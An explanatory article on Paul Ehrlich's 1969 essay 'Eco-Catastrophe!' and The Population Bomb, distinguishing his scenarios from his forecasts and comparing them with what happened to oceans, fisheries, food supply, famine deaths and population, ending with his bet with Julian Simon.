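# Paul Ehrlich's "Eco-Catastrophe!" (1969) and its use in arguments about AI doom forecasts

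## What Ehrlich wrote, and which parts were predictions

The American biologist Paul Ehrlich published the essay "Eco-Catastrophe!" in Ramparts magazine in September 1969. Most of it is an imagined history of the next decade, in which pesticides kill ocean life by 1979 and there is mass famine. Together with Ehrlich's book *The Population Bomb* (1968), it became a standard example of a failed prediction of doom, and people who doubt warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) cite it for that reason.

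At the start of 1968 Ehrlich was an entomologist at Stanford University, known to other biologists for his work on how butterflies and flowering plants evolve together but hardly known to the public, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*. He wrote that book, *The Population Bomb*, in the evenings over three weeks. By 1970 it had sold more than a million copies, and he went on to appear more than twenty times on Johnny Carson's Tonight Show, as a former student recalls in Bruce Byers Consulting's *Remembering Ecologist Paul Ehrlich*. His outlook was neo-Malthusian. A historian writing in The Conversation's *A long fuse* places him in a line of thought that began with Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who argued in 1798 that population growth would outrun food unless something checked it. Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93.

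### The argument of The Population Bomb

Ehrlich's argument starts with the arithmetic of population growth. Leaving migration aside, a population grows each year by its births minus its deaths. With 30 births and 10 deaths per thousand people, it grows by 2 per cent a year. Because growth compounds, it doubles in about 35 years (roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate). World population once took about a thousand years to double. By 1968, on Ehrlich's figures, it took 37, and many poor countries were doubling in only 20 to 35 because medicine and insecticides had cut deaths while births stayed high. Growth had to end either through people having fewer children, which Ehrlich called the "birth rate solution", or through war, famine and disease, the "death rate solution".

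Ehrlich based his date on the food supply. He wrote that food production in poor countries had fallen behind population growth around 1958, and that bad harvests in 1965 and 1966 had then cut the world's food per person by 2 per cent. The United States shipped a quarter of its 1966 wheat crop to India. He concluded that the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

Ehrlich wrote about famine in his own voice and mostly without conditions. He began the prologue by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, and that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programmes anyone started. He allowed that such programmes might save many lives, but said nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Further on, he admitted that the scale of the famines was hard to guess, but insisted that "there will be famines."

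One passage in the same chapter is softer. Ehrlich wrote that if the optimists were right, the existing level of misery would last for perhaps two more decades. If the pessimists were right, massive famines would come possibly in the early 1970s and "certainly by the early 1980's". He thought most of the evidence favoured the pessimists and wanted governments to plan as if the pessimists were right. He was therefore calling famine the more probable of two outcomes. Critics instead quote the prologue, which allows for only one.

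He also made narrower claims that a reader could check. He had yet to meet anyone familiar with India who thought the country would feed itself by 1971, "if ever". He also quoted the food expert Raymond Ewell, who could not see how India would feed 200 million more people by 1980. He said only that the new high-yield wheat and rice were hopeful signs whose potential nobody could yet judge.

### The story in "Eco-Catastrophe!"

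The essay sets the disaster in the sea instead of in the fields. Ehrlich had already touched on the danger to the sea in the book, where he quoted the ecologist LaMonte Cole's warning that pollution might be poisoning diatoms, tiny floating plants that produce much of the world's oxygen. Ehrlich added that a laboratory study had since found that the insecticide DDT reduced photosynthesis in them. But he cautioned that the atmosphere holds so much oxygen that any loss would be very slow, and that people would run short of food long before they ran short of oxygen.

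In the essay, Ehrlich turned the possibility into a dated chain of events. It begins with a real finding from 1968, that DDT slows photosynthesis in sea plants. In the story, DDT and other chlorinated hydrocarbons keep building up in the water. A few kinds of plankton become resistant and crowd out the rest, and the effects spread up the food chain to the fish. One fishery after another fails, including the Peruvian anchovy fishery.

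On land, the high-yield farming of the Green Revolution disappoints after a few good harvests. Insects become resistant to the old pesticides, and governments turn to a powerful new one, which Ehrlich invented for the story. It too ends up in the sea. By late summer 1979 the ocean is dead, and the countries that relied on its fish face immediate starvation. The notorious figure for American life expectancy also comes from this part of the essay, where officials in the story project that it will fall to 42 years by 1980 because of pesticides.

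After the fictional part, Ehrlich called the story a scenario but told readers that they were already a long way into it, because everything dated before 1970 had really happened and much of the rest extended trends already visible. He attributed the timing of the great famines to unnamed experts, some of whom expected them by 1975 and others in the 1980s. This is close to the softer passage in the book.

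### Scenarios and forecasts

Ehrlich's defenders usually say that critics have mistaken scenarios for forecasts. A scenario describes an imagined course of events to show what could happen, while a forecast claims that a stated event will happen, or has a stated chance of happening, by a stated time. A scenario can be useful even if no detail of it comes true. If "Eco-Catastrophe!" is only a scenario, the fact that the oceans survived past 1979 does not refute it.

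*The Population Bomb* supports the defence well. Ehrlich introduced three scenarios there as "just possibilities, not predictions" and promised that none of them would come true as stated.

- **Scenario I** runs from 1972 to 1973. Famine in China feeds a widening war in South-East Asia, the United States uses nuclear weapons, and fallout from five Chinese bombs kills more than 100 million Americans.
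- **Scenario II** opens in 1979, after a decade of famines on three continents. Plague has killed 65 per cent of Egypt's starving population, the Atlantic and Pacific fisheries are in irreversible decline, and pollution and pesticides have overtaken heart disease as the leading killer of Americans. A nuclear war in 1980 leaves the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable.
- **Scenario III** is the one he called cheerful. The United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries it considers beyond hope, the Pope accepts contraception and abortion, and the rich countries plan a recovery for 1985, when "the major die-back will be over".

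It would be unfair to say that Ehrlich predicted a Chinese submarine attack on California in 1973. The details of "Eco-Catastrophe!", such as the year 1979 and the life expectancy of 42, are also parts of a story rather than predictions. The article reads like an expansion of Scenario II, with its ruined fisheries and lethal pesticides.

Ehrlich's disclaimer itself contains a prediction. He wrote that the scenarios would not come true as stated, but that they described "the kinds of disasters that will occur as mankind slips into the famine decades". All three include mass famine. Even the most optimistic one assumes that as many as half a billion people starve, and Ehrlich challenged his readers to write a more hopeful one. An author who puts the same event in every future he describes has forecast that event, whatever he calls the individual stories. The inference is hardly needed here,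 since Ehrlich asserts the famine outright in the prologue.

The defence works for the plots but not for the famine. The death of the ocean is an intermediate case. In the book, Ehrlich treated the poisoning of the sea as a danger nobody could rule out, and in the essay's commentary he called his story an extension of real trends. These are serious warnings that encourage readers to think the outcome likely, but outside the fiction he gave no probability or date for it.

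### The Playboy interview

In 1970 Ehrlich gave a long interview to Playboy, part of it recorded the day after the first Earth Day, in which he spoke for himself rather than through a fictional scenario. The interviewer began by asking why he said the death of the world was imminent. Ehrlich answered, without disputing the premise, that the human population was about five times too large and was living by using up its capital.

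Several of his claims there have dates. He said air pollution "could very easily lead to massive starvation in the United States" within two decades, and perhaps within five years, because it was changing the weather and the country had less than a year's food in reserve. He called a worldwide plague a possibility, then corrected this in the same sentence to an "eventual certainty". His example was the Marburg virus, which had infected about thirty people in Germany and Yugoslavia in 1967 and killed seven. He thought two billion people might have died if it had spread.

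These claims are harder to score than the famine claim. "Could very easily" is weaker than "will", and Ehrlich set no deadline for the plague he called certain. Still, it was extreme to say that starvation could very easily happen in the United States within twenty years, which is a much stronger claim than saying it was conceivable. Ehrlich also told the magazine that there might be time, "not much, but enough to turn things around", which makes the forecast conditional on what people did next. Two years earlier, in the prologue, he had said that hundreds of millions would starve regardless.

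### How readers took it

Editors at the time treated "Eco-Catastrophe!" as both environmental writing and science fiction. Garrett De Bell reprinted it in *The Environmental Handbook* (1970), a paperback prepared for the teach-in that became Earth Day. It also appeared in a collection of Ramparts articles, alongside reporting on oil spills and plutonium, according to the contents list in the library catalogue NOBLE. Author Wars' catalogue entry, *Eco-Catastrophe!*, classes it as short fiction and lists it in *Best SF: 1969*. sfadb's *Frederik Pohl*, an index of that editor's anthologies, shows that he used it twice.

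Early readers noticed the difference between the stories and the claims, but it did little to reassure them. The reviewer of *The Population Bomb* in *Earth Read-Out* (1969), a column in the underground newspaper Fifth Estate, quoted the opening sentences on famine as fact and the scenarios as scenarios, and was convinced that there was a "planetary ecological emergency". A month after the Ramparts essay, Short (1969) wrote in *All About the End of the World*, in the Harvard Crimson, that the world would end within twenty or thirty years. He said that a single wrecked tanker of DDT could stop the ocean's plants from replacing the oxygen people breathe, and that the trade term for such an event was "eco-catastrophe". But Ehrlich had written that mankind would be extinct from other causes long before the oxygen ran out.

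### Who said what, and when

Much of the later argument relies on unreliable lists of quotations, which mix Ehrlich's own assertions with lines from his fiction and give different dates for the same words. The table separates the best-known quotations by origin.

| Claim | Source and date | Whose claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| "hundreds of millions" will starve in the 1970s | *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Ehrlich's own, unconditional |
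| "everybody will disappear in a cloud of blue steam in 20 years" | New York Times, 10 August 1969, according to a later blog post | Ehrlich's own, with the proviso "unless we are extremely lucky" |
| US life expectancy of 42 by 1980 | "Eco-Catastrophe!", September 1969 | Officials in the story |
| Most victims of the coming cataclysm have "already been born" | Credited both to "Eco-Catastrophe!" and to CBS in 1970; the essay's commentary is the likelier origin | Ehrlich's own |
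| "100-200 million people per year" will starve | Dated both 1968 and 1970; original unconfirmed | Reported as Ehrlich's own |
| Massive starvation in the US within two decades | Playboy, 1970 | Ehrlich's own, as something that "could" happen |
| US population of 22.6 million by 1999 | Credited to "Eco-Catastrophe!"; probably a later piece in The Progressive | Probably a scenario |

*Paul Ehrlich's Cloud of Blue Steam*, the blog post behind the "blue steam" entry, gives a newspaper and a date for the quotation, which most such lists don't. Its author is openly hostile to Ehrlich. If the quotation is accurate, it is among the most damaging, because it has a deadline and isn't presented as fiction. The proviso about luck weakens it only slightly.

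Angry Bear's *Paul Ehrlich and me* (2026), posted in the month Ehrlich died, shows how the errors build up. It quotes at length a critic who says Ehrlich forecast in 1970 that pesticides would cause American life expectancy to fall *by* 42 years by 1980. The original projection was a fall *to* 42 years. Americans then lived to about 70, so the critic's version implies a lifespan of about 28. The critic also presents this as Ehrlich's own forecast, without mentioning that the projection came from a story.

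The same critic says Ehrlich predicted that deaths by 1985 would reduce the world's population to "some acceptable level, like 1.5 billion people". Both numbers occur in Scenario III of *The Population Bomb*, but there 1985 is the year the dying ends and 1.5 billion is a target for 2100. Ehrlich may also have made the quoted prediction in a speech or an interview, but anyone who attributes it to him needs the original source. The first page of his book is enough to support the charge that he wrongly forecast mass famine.

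## What happened to the oceans, the food supply and human lives

Ehrlich predicted that damage to the oceans would reduce the food supply and that people would die as a result. He had some evidence for each step in 1969, and parts of the prediction came true, though often for reasons other than the ones he gave.

### The plants of the sea

The story drew on a 1968 paper in Science by the biologist Charles Wurster. He reported that a few parts per billion of DDT in water reduced photosynthesis in laboratory cultures of four species of phytoplankton, the microscopic floating plants at the base of the ocean's food chain. He found the same effect in a natural plankton sample from Woods Hole, Massachusetts, so it was not limited to laboratory strains.

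Wurster's experiment tested only what DDT does once it is in the water, which is far from showing that the ocean would die. For the ocean to die as it does in Ehrlich's story, DDT in open water would have to reach the levels in Wurster's flasks, and hardier species would have to fail to replace the ones that declined.

Scientists at Ehrlich's own university doubted that DDT in the open sea would ever reach the concentrations that did harm in experiments. In mid-1969, a few months before the essay, staff and students at Stanford's Hopkins Marine Station wrote *A Summary on DDT* to support a bill banning the insecticide in California. It gave the concentration of DDT in seawater as a few parts per trillion, about a thousandth of the dose in the experiments. It said that harmful concentrations "do not occur in the open sea, and are not anticipated there", though bays that received farm drainage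 might approach them. DDT barely dissolves in water, which can hold no more than about 1.2 parts per billion, and any excess has to cling to particles. Nobody had yet reported damage to wild plankton. The group had no reason to play down the danger, since it was campaigning for a ban and feared disaster for coastal fisheries.

DDT does its worst damage at the top of the food chain. It dissolves in fat and stays there, so an animal accumulates the DDT from everything it eats, while the floating plants at the bottom of the chain get the smallest dose. Time's *Pesticide into Pest*, published in July 1969, gave the example of Long Island Sound. The water held 3 parts per trillion, the animal plankton 40 parts per billion, and birds such as cormorants and ospreys 25 parts per million, roughly eight million times the level in the water. DDT interferes with the hormones that help birds form eggshells.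 On Anacapa Island in California, the brown pelican's last known breeding ground on the west coast north of Mexico, every egg laid in 1969 broke before hatching, according to Hopkins Marine Station. Lake Michigan's coho salmon fishery closed after tests found up to 19 parts per million in the fish, against a legal limit of 5.

Journalists made the plankton finding sound more alarming than it was. Time described Wurster's threshold as a few parts per billion in the plankton, but the figure referred to the water around them. Animal plankton in Long Island Sound already carried about ten times that amount, so a reader could conclude that the damage was under way. Time also put phytoplankton's share of the earth's oxygen production at 70 per cent, and three months later Short put it at 90.

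*Chlorinated hydrocarbon pollutants and photosynthesis of marine phytoplankton*, published in Science in 1975, reported that DDT and industrial chemicals called PCBs slow cell division in phytoplankton. A treated culture fixes less carbon in total because it has fewer cells, but each cell photosynthesises as well as before. In open water, other species can use the light and nutrients that the affected ones leave, so the paper concluded that total marine photosynthesis would probably not fall. One part of Ehrlich's story remained plausible, because the chemicals could still favour some species over others and so affect the animals that graze on them.

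In June 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT. The plankton were safe mainly because DDT in the open sea had never come near the harmful dose, rather than because of the ban, which came late and covered one country. American use had been falling for a decade while use abroad grew, and the Hopkins group expected DDT to go on accumulating in the sea even if everyone stopped using it at once. The ban more plausibly helped birds. The bald eagle, the peregrine falcon and the brown pelican have all recovered enough since then to come off the US endangered list.

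### Fisheries

The oceans did not die in 1979. The world's fish catch reached 56 million tonnes in 1969 and grew by about 2 per cent a year through the 1970s and 1980s before levelling off, according to the UN Atlas of the Oceans' *Trends in capture fisheries development*. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, notes in *Five takeaways from the FAO SOFIA report 2026* (2026) that the wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s. In 2024 it was 92 million tonnes, including 80 million from the sea, according to Rural 21's *Global fisheries and aquaculture production reaches new highs*, which uses figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Fish farms now produce more than the wild catch.

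Ehrlich correctly predicted one collapse. The Peruvian anchovy fishery, then the world's largest, fails in his story, and it did fail in 1972. Peru's catch fell from about 12 million tonnes in 1970 to about 2 million in 1973. The loss was large enough to reduce the world catch, from 67.8 million tonnes in 1971 to 64 million in 1972, according to the FAO series on IndexMundi's *World*. Ehrlich was right about the collapse but not its cause. Overfishing had depleted the stock before a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, reduced it further. The stock later recovered. When Alaska pollock overtook it in 2014, the anchovy had been the world's most-caught species for over a decade, according to Eurasia Review's *UN Agency Warns Global Fish Stocks Cannot Keep Up With Record Consumption*.

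Boats can keep landings up by going farther out, so a steady catch doesn't prove that the sea is healthy. In *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, Pauly and Zeller added estimates of unreported fishing to the official numbers. They concluded that the marine catch had peaked at 130 million tonnes, not the reported 86 million, and had since declined much more steeply than in the official figures. By the mid-2010s fleets were overfishing almost a third of commercial stocks, three times the share in 1974. According to MSC (2026), 62.4 per cent of stocks are at sustainable levels, down from 64.5 per cent two years earlier. Coral reefs have also suffered badly, mainly from overheated water.

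Ehrlich was right to expect trouble in the sea, but it came from overfishing and warming, and developed over decades. Some of his contemporaries made much more accurate forecasts. According to FAO, the fisheries scientist John Gulland estimated in 1971 that the traditional marine species could yield about 100 million tonnes a year. Landings had been growing by 6 per cent a year, but the official total later levelled off a little below his estimate.

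### The food supply

Ehrlich's case was stronger on land. The harvests of 1965 and 1966 had been bad, and insects were becoming resistant to pesticides. The Hopkins group counted nearly 150 pest species that could survive DDT. He was wrong about the new wheat and rice, which in the essay disappoint after a few good years.

Norman Borlaug, the American plant breeder who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his part in the Green Revolution, explained in a lecture how the crops worked. Senator Packwood (1971) entered the lecture in the Congressional Record in *Population Growth*. Traditional wheat is tall, and heavily fertilised plants tend to fall over under the weight of their grain. Breeders in Mexico developed short varieties that stay upright and produce 20 to 25 extra kilograms of grain for each kilogram of nitrogen, compared with about 10 for the old wheat.

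As well as good seed, farmers needed water, fertiliser, credit and a fair price for their grain, and governments had to organise all of this at once. Indian farmers sank about 70,000 private wells in the 1969–70 season alone, and the country's use of nitrogen fertiliser more than doubled in five years. With careful timing, a farmer who had been getting 2.5 tonnes of wheat and rice a year from a hectare could now get 12.

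India imported 250 tonnes of the Mexican seed in 1965 and 18,000 tonnes the next year. Its wheat harvest rose from a record 12.3 million tonnes in 1965 to 16.5 million in 1968 and 20 million in 1970. West Pakistan became self-sufficient in wheat in 1968. By the end of 1970 Borlaug considered India close to self-sufficiency, though nobody Ehrlich had met thought it could get there by 1971.

Some of this was already visible when Ramparts published the essay, though a careful reader might have attributed two good harvests to luck. Borlaug cautioned that only wheat, rice and maize had gained much, mostly on irrigated land. He thought the new methods could feed people for about three decades, a "breathing space" in which to slow population growth.

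The gains in crop yields lasted longer than Ehrlich estimated. Between 1960 and 2000, yields in developing countries rose by 208 per cent for wheat, 157 per cent for maize and 109 per cent for rice, according to *The Role of Vegetable Genetic Resources in Nutrition Security and Vegetable Breeding*. *Climate change and modernization drive structural realignments in European grain production* reports that world cereal output almost quadrupled from 1961 to 2017 on only about 13 per cent more land. Population grew from about 3.1 billion to 7.5 billion over the same period. Wheat output rose from 222 million tonnes in 1961 to 808 million in 2022, according to *Advances in genome editing in plants within an evolving regulatory landscape*, which works out at an increase from about 72 to 101 kilograms per person.

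Ehrlich would probably have been wrong about the scale of the famine even if the new crops had failed, as he predicted. *Lessons From the Aftermaths of Green Revolution on Food System and Health* cites estimates that the calorie supply would have declined by 11 to 13 per cent without them. That decline would have pushed many more people into hunger, but it is much smaller than the collapse he described.

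Hunger has declined but not disappeared. A scathing obituary in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, says that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent around 1970 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. The later figure is for the whole world, so the comparison somewhat overstates the decline. The number of hungry people began rising again after 2015 and was about 820 million in 2018.

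### Deaths from famine

The forecast attributed to Ehrlich of 100 to 200 million deaths a year amounts to 1 to 2 billion over a decade, when the world population was 3.7 billion. The prologue of *The Population Bomb* gives a lower figure of "hundreds of millions" of deaths in the 1970s. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025) lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. Excluding Biafra, where most of the war came before 1970, those of the 1970s killed about 3.3 million people and those of the 1980s about 1.6 million. Even the prologue's figure was at least 60 times too high.

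| Famine | Estimated deaths | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Biafra), 1968–70 | 1,300,000 | War and blockade |
| Sahel, 1969–74 | 101,000 | Drought, poverty among nomads |
| Ethiopia, 1973–74 | 200,000 | Drought, feudal landholding, failed relief |
| Bangladesh, 1974 | 1,500,000 | Floods, legacy of civil war, US cut in food aid |
| China (Henan), 1975 | 230,000 | Floods, failed relief |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1,210,000 | Khmer Rouge policies |
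| East Timor, 1975–79 | 103,000 | Indonesian counterinsurgency |
| Mozambique, 1981–85 | 300,000 | War, drought |
| Ethiopia, 1983–85 | 800,000 | Drought, war, forced resettlement |
| Sudan (west and Red Sea), 1984–85 | 240,000 | Drought, economic policy, failed relief |
| Sudan (south), 1987–88 | 250,000 | War and siege |

These numbers are rough. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) estimates 500,000 to 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh and 1.2 to 2 million in Cambodia. But no plausible revision would bring the death toll close to Ehrlich's figures. The Institute for Family Studies' *Ehrlich's Life Is Over*, which is hostile to him, correctly says that fewer than 4 million people starved in the 1970s.

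The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killed about 130 million people in the century before 1970 and fewer than 9 million from then until 2022. At the rate attributed to Ehrlich, famine would have killed roughly as many people in one year as it did in that century. Still, it was not absurd in 1968 to fear a famine that would kill tens of millions. The deadliest famine ever recorded had ended only a few years earlier, after killing perhaps 36 million people in China between 1958 and 1962, though demographers could not begin to measure it until China released data in the early 1980s.

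The causes of famine also fit the forecast badly. Ehrlich expected population to outrun the food supply, but war or government policy caused many of the deaths. Even in Bangladesh in 1974, a poor and crowded country that seems to fit his forecast best, research cited by Our World in Data found no significant drop in food per person that year. Floods led people to expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation pushed prices beyond what the poor could pay. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a severe drought in 1972–73 led to far fewer deaths because the government employed as many as 5 million people on public works, so they had money for food. Researchers still disagree over whether about 130,000 people died there or hardly any.

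Famine deaths have also risen again. The World Peace Foundation finds that famines killed as many people in the last five years of its data as in all of the 1990s. War caused the two largest famines to begin since 2020, in the Central African Republic and in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

### The dispute over hunger deaths

Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who co-wrote *The Population Bomb* without credit, answered their critics in 2009 in *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They counted deaths from diseases that hunger makes fatal as well as deaths from starvation in famines.

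Famine figures already include part of this. Most people who die in a famine die of infections, and the catalogue behind Our World in Data's *Deaths from famines by region and decade* (2025) counts them. It leaves out chronic hunger, which kills people year after year without an acute crisis. The historian who defended Ehrlich in The Conversation estimated that chronic hunger killed about 8,500 young children a day in 2018, or roughly 3 million a year. If the rate in the 1970s was two or three times as high, the total for the decade would be 60 to 90 million, and the total over several decades would reach the hundreds of millions.

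The wider count supports Ehrlich's claim that hunger was killing people on an enormous scale, which critics miss when they cite only the famine figures. But it doesn't show that his forecast was right, because chronic hunger already existed in 1968 and he predicted something new on top of it, by a deadline in the 1970s. In the softer passage of his own book, he describes the continuation of existing misery as the outcome if the optimists are right. The toll also depends heavily on the definition. According to Our World in Data, almost half a million people a year died directly from too little food energy or protein in the 1990s, a small fraction of the total when disease is included.

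### Death rates, lifespans and population

The world death rate is a clearer test because it doesn't require deciding which deaths hunger caused. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent a substantial rise, but the rate fell from 12 per thousand people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to figures in Reason. A young population can have a low death rate even if people die early, but life expectancy also rose, from 57 years to 73.

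Officials in Ehrlich's story projected that American life expectancy would be 42 in 1980. It was about 74, and has since reached a record 79, according to an opinion column in The Mining Journal (2026). The National Association of Scholars' *Paul Ehrlich's Doom and Gloom* reports that the age-adjusted death rate fell from 1,305 per 100,000 people in 1968 to 724. The Altoona Mirror's version of the Mining Journal column (2026) attributes several more predictions to Ehrlich, including that the United States would have food rationing by 1980 and that the generation of Americans born after the Second World War would not live past 50. If he made them, they failed too. The oldest members of that generation are now about 80.

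Ehrlich was right about population growth. The world had 3.5 billion people in 1968 and has 8.3 billion now. The population took about 43 years to double, rather than the 37 he gave, because birth rates fell. In over half of all countries, women now have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number needed to keep the population steady. The United Nations expects the world total to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080. Growth is ending because of lower birth rates, which Ehrlich called the birth rate solution, but most of the increase he thought the world could not feed has already happened.

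| Claim | Made in | Due by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT and other pesticides kill the ocean | 1969, in fiction | 1979 | Open-sea levels stayed far below the harmful dose |
| Major fisheries fail | 1969, in fiction | 1970s | Peru's anchovy fishery collapsed in 1972 and later recovered; the world catch rose |
| High-yield crops disappoint | 1969, in fiction | 1970s | Cereal output almost quadrupled from 1961 to 2017 |
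| India cannot feed itself | 1968 | 1971 | Close to self-sufficient by the end of 1970 |
| Hundreds of millions starve | 1968 | 1970s | About 3.3 million famine deaths; perhaps 60–90 million with chronic hunger |
| World death rate rises substantially | 1968 | No firm date | Fell from 12 to 8 per thousand by 2023 |
| US life expectancy falls to 42 | 1969, in fiction | 1980 | About 74 |
| World population doubles in 37 years at current growth | 1968 | About 2005 | Doubled in about 43 years |

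## Why the forecast failed, and how Ehrlich answered

Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would double, but he was wrong about what would follow, mainly because he misjudged natural limits and people's ability to respond to them.

### The fruit flies in the bottle

In ecology, carrying capacity is the largest population an environment can support over the long run. Ehrlich explained it to Playboy with a bottle of fruit flies. A pair of flies in a bottle with some food will breed until their waste fouls the food and the supply runs low, and then most of them die. In a bigger bottle the same thing happens later, to more flies. Ehrlich thought technology was only giving people a bigger bottle, and that unless something also checked births, more of them would die in the end.

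Ehrlich's historical example was Ireland, where, by his figures, the potato let the population grow from 2 million to 8 million. When blight destroyed the crop in the 1840s, about a million people starved and 2 million emigrated. He expected the Green Revolution to end the same way, because it also relied on planting large areas with a single vulnerable crop.

Ehrlich accepted that carrying capacity could rise, but he thought it could not rise much further or for long. He said he and his wife knew "almost exactly" which technical advances were possible, and that disaster was the most likely outcome even under the most optimistic assumptions. He cited scientists who thought the world should eventually hold at most 500 million people, about a seventh of the number then alive.

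Unlike flies, people can improve their food supply and decide to have fewer young. Fish supplies show how much this difference matters. Ehrlich told Playboy that the sea could yield at most 100 to 150 million tonnes of fish a year, and he swore at the idea of farming it. His limit for the wild catch was reasonable, but he concluded that there would be less fish per person if the population doubled. There is now more fish per person because of fish farming.

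Ehrlich also dismissed the new wheat and rice for a poor reason. In 1948 Time had reported that agricultural experts expected to be able to feed everyone by 1960, and they had failed. Ehrlich told their successors to "shut up and get back to work" until they could feed the people already alive. He judged the new crops by that old forecast instead of by the harvests, which were already rising.

### Growth rates and countermeasures

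Ehrlich calculated that if the population kept growing at its then-current rate, there would be 100 people on every square yard of the earth's surface in 900 years. He said growth would stop long before then, but he expected it to stop disastrously. He thought family planning had already failed, because most parents who had large families wanted them.

A modest fall in the birth rate has a large effect over time. Growing at 2 per cent a year, the 3.6 billion people alive in 1970 would become 14.4 billion after 70 years. If births fell from 30 to 20 per thousand and deaths stayed at 10, growth would slow to 1 per cent a year, and the population would reach 7.2 billion in the same time.

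Whether people go hungry depends on how fast food output grows relative to population. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year and food output by 1.5 per cent, food per person falls by about a tenth in twenty years. If food output grows by 2.5 per cent, food per person rises by about a tenth. An error of one percentage point in the growth rate of food output is therefore enough to turn a forecast of improvement into one of decline.

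The economics writer Noah Smith blames this kind of extrapolation in Noahpinion's *Why Paul Ehrlich got everything wrong*. He argues that Ehrlich and similar writers extended exponential curves and ignored what people would do about the problem. Countermeasures are "a dampening force" that slows a trend before it reaches catastrophe. Plant breeders raised yields, and new contraceptives let couples choose how many children to have. Births also fell because people moved to cities and spent longer in school, changes that were mostly not meant to reduce births. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at about the time Ehrlich was writing and has since fallen by more than half.

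Smith's account explains the failure well, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance. He says that countermeasures only sometimes avert a catastrophe, and that there is probably no general method for telling a realistic warning from an exaggerated one. A careful forecaster in 1968 could not have known that countermeasures would be enough, but Ehrlich was wrong to write as if he knew they would not be.

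### Did the warning prevent the famine?

A self-defeating warning is one that fails to come true because people act on it. If Ehrlich's warning was self-defeating, the absence of mass famine is to his credit. But the warning must have led people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and what they did must have been enough to prevent the famine.

The most important countermeasure, high-yield wheat, was already underway before *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968. India was importing Mexican wheat seed in 1965, and the breeding work behind it was older still. As Noahpinion points out, Borlaug and his colleagues knew without Ehrlich's warning that a growing population would be hard to feed.

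Smaller families could not have saved the hundreds of millions of people who were forecast to starve in the 1970s, because a young population keeps growing long after couples start having fewer children. Ehrlich made this point himself, and he was right. He told Playboy that 37 per cent of the world's people were under 15 and had yet to have children, so the population would keep growing rapidly for at least thirty years even if every couple stopped at two from that day.

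His book probably did have an effect in the United States. Smithsonian magazine credits it with giving "a huge jolt" to the young environmental movement. Ehrlich was also president of Zero Population Growth, a group that campaigned for abortion reform and smog control, and just before the first Earth Day he spoke on television for over an hour to tens of millions of people. He plausibly helped make contraception easier to discuss and pollution laws easier to pass, but mostly in a country that was in no danger of famine.

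Other governments also acted out of concern about population. Smith's best example is Iran, where worry about the food supply led religious leaders to set up a voluntary and very effective family planning programme in the 1990s. That was too late to affect whether Ehrlich's forecast came true, and the worry may not have come from him.

The defence is more convincing for the neo-Malthusian tradition as a whole than for Ehrlich alone. As a student, Ehrlich had read William Vogt's *Road to Survival*, a 1948 warning about overpopulation. Decades of such warnings may well have encouraged governments and scientists to work on food and contraception. Ehrlich also ruled the defence out in advance. He wrote in his prologue that no programme could prevent the famine, and in 1970 he said it would be "too late" if nothing had happened by the 1972 election.

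### Were only the dates wrong?

In 1970 Ehrlich said he would take an even bet that England would not exist in the year 2000. When the New York Times asked him about such statements in 2015, he answered that timing means something "very very different" to an ecologist than to an average person. Econlib (2015), an economics blog, replied that if this excuse were allowed, nobody could ever be wrong. The excuse also doesn't seem to fit the England prediction, which named a specific year.

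He had used the same argument much earlier to defend Malthus. When the Playboy interviewer pointed out that Malthus's predictions, by then more than 170 years old, had failed, Ehrlich said that Malthus was fundamentally right and "just got the timing wrong".

No observation can count against a theory that predicts only that disaster will come eventually. The theory becomes testable if it also predicts what should happen in the meantime. If the world has far more people than it can support, food per person should fall and death rates should rise as the population grows. For half a century, food per person has mostly risen and death rates have mostly fallen.

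Ehrlich also answered that humanity was supporting itself "only by spending our capital", such as fossil fuels, minerals and fresh water. A family that lives on its savings can look prosperous until the money runs out, so good harvests today would not prove that the system was sound. This is a serious argument, and the spread of overfishing is some evidence for it. But testing it requires saying which resource is running out and when its loss will start to reduce the food supply. Ehrlich did so in 1970 for several metals, and said that lead, zinc and tin would probably be exhausted by the end of the century, but they were not.

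Nearly fifty years later, Ehrlich told Smithsonian magazine that the decline in hunger was only temporary, and that a rise in the death rate was still more likely than a voluntary fall in births. Even if he turns out to be right about a later century, the forecast still failed, because its dates made it urgent. A government that expects famine in five years will consider measures it would reject if the danger were a hundred years away.

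### The bet with Julian Simon

Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, thought shortages of raw materials were temporary. When the price of a material rises, people use less of it, look for new supplies, recycle it and invent substitutes. According to Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, Simon expected these responses to leave prices lower than before the shortage.

In 1980 Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and bet that they would become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and put a notional $200 on each. Under the contract, as described in Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), Simon agreed to sell them the same quantities in September 1990 at the 1980 price. If prices had risen after adjusting for inflation,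 Simon would owe Ehrlich's group the difference, and if prices had fallen, the group would owe Simon.

Over the decade the world's population grew by a fifth, yet all five metals fell in price. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He was not gracious about losing, and said in a speech that the one thing the world would never run out of was "imbeciles".

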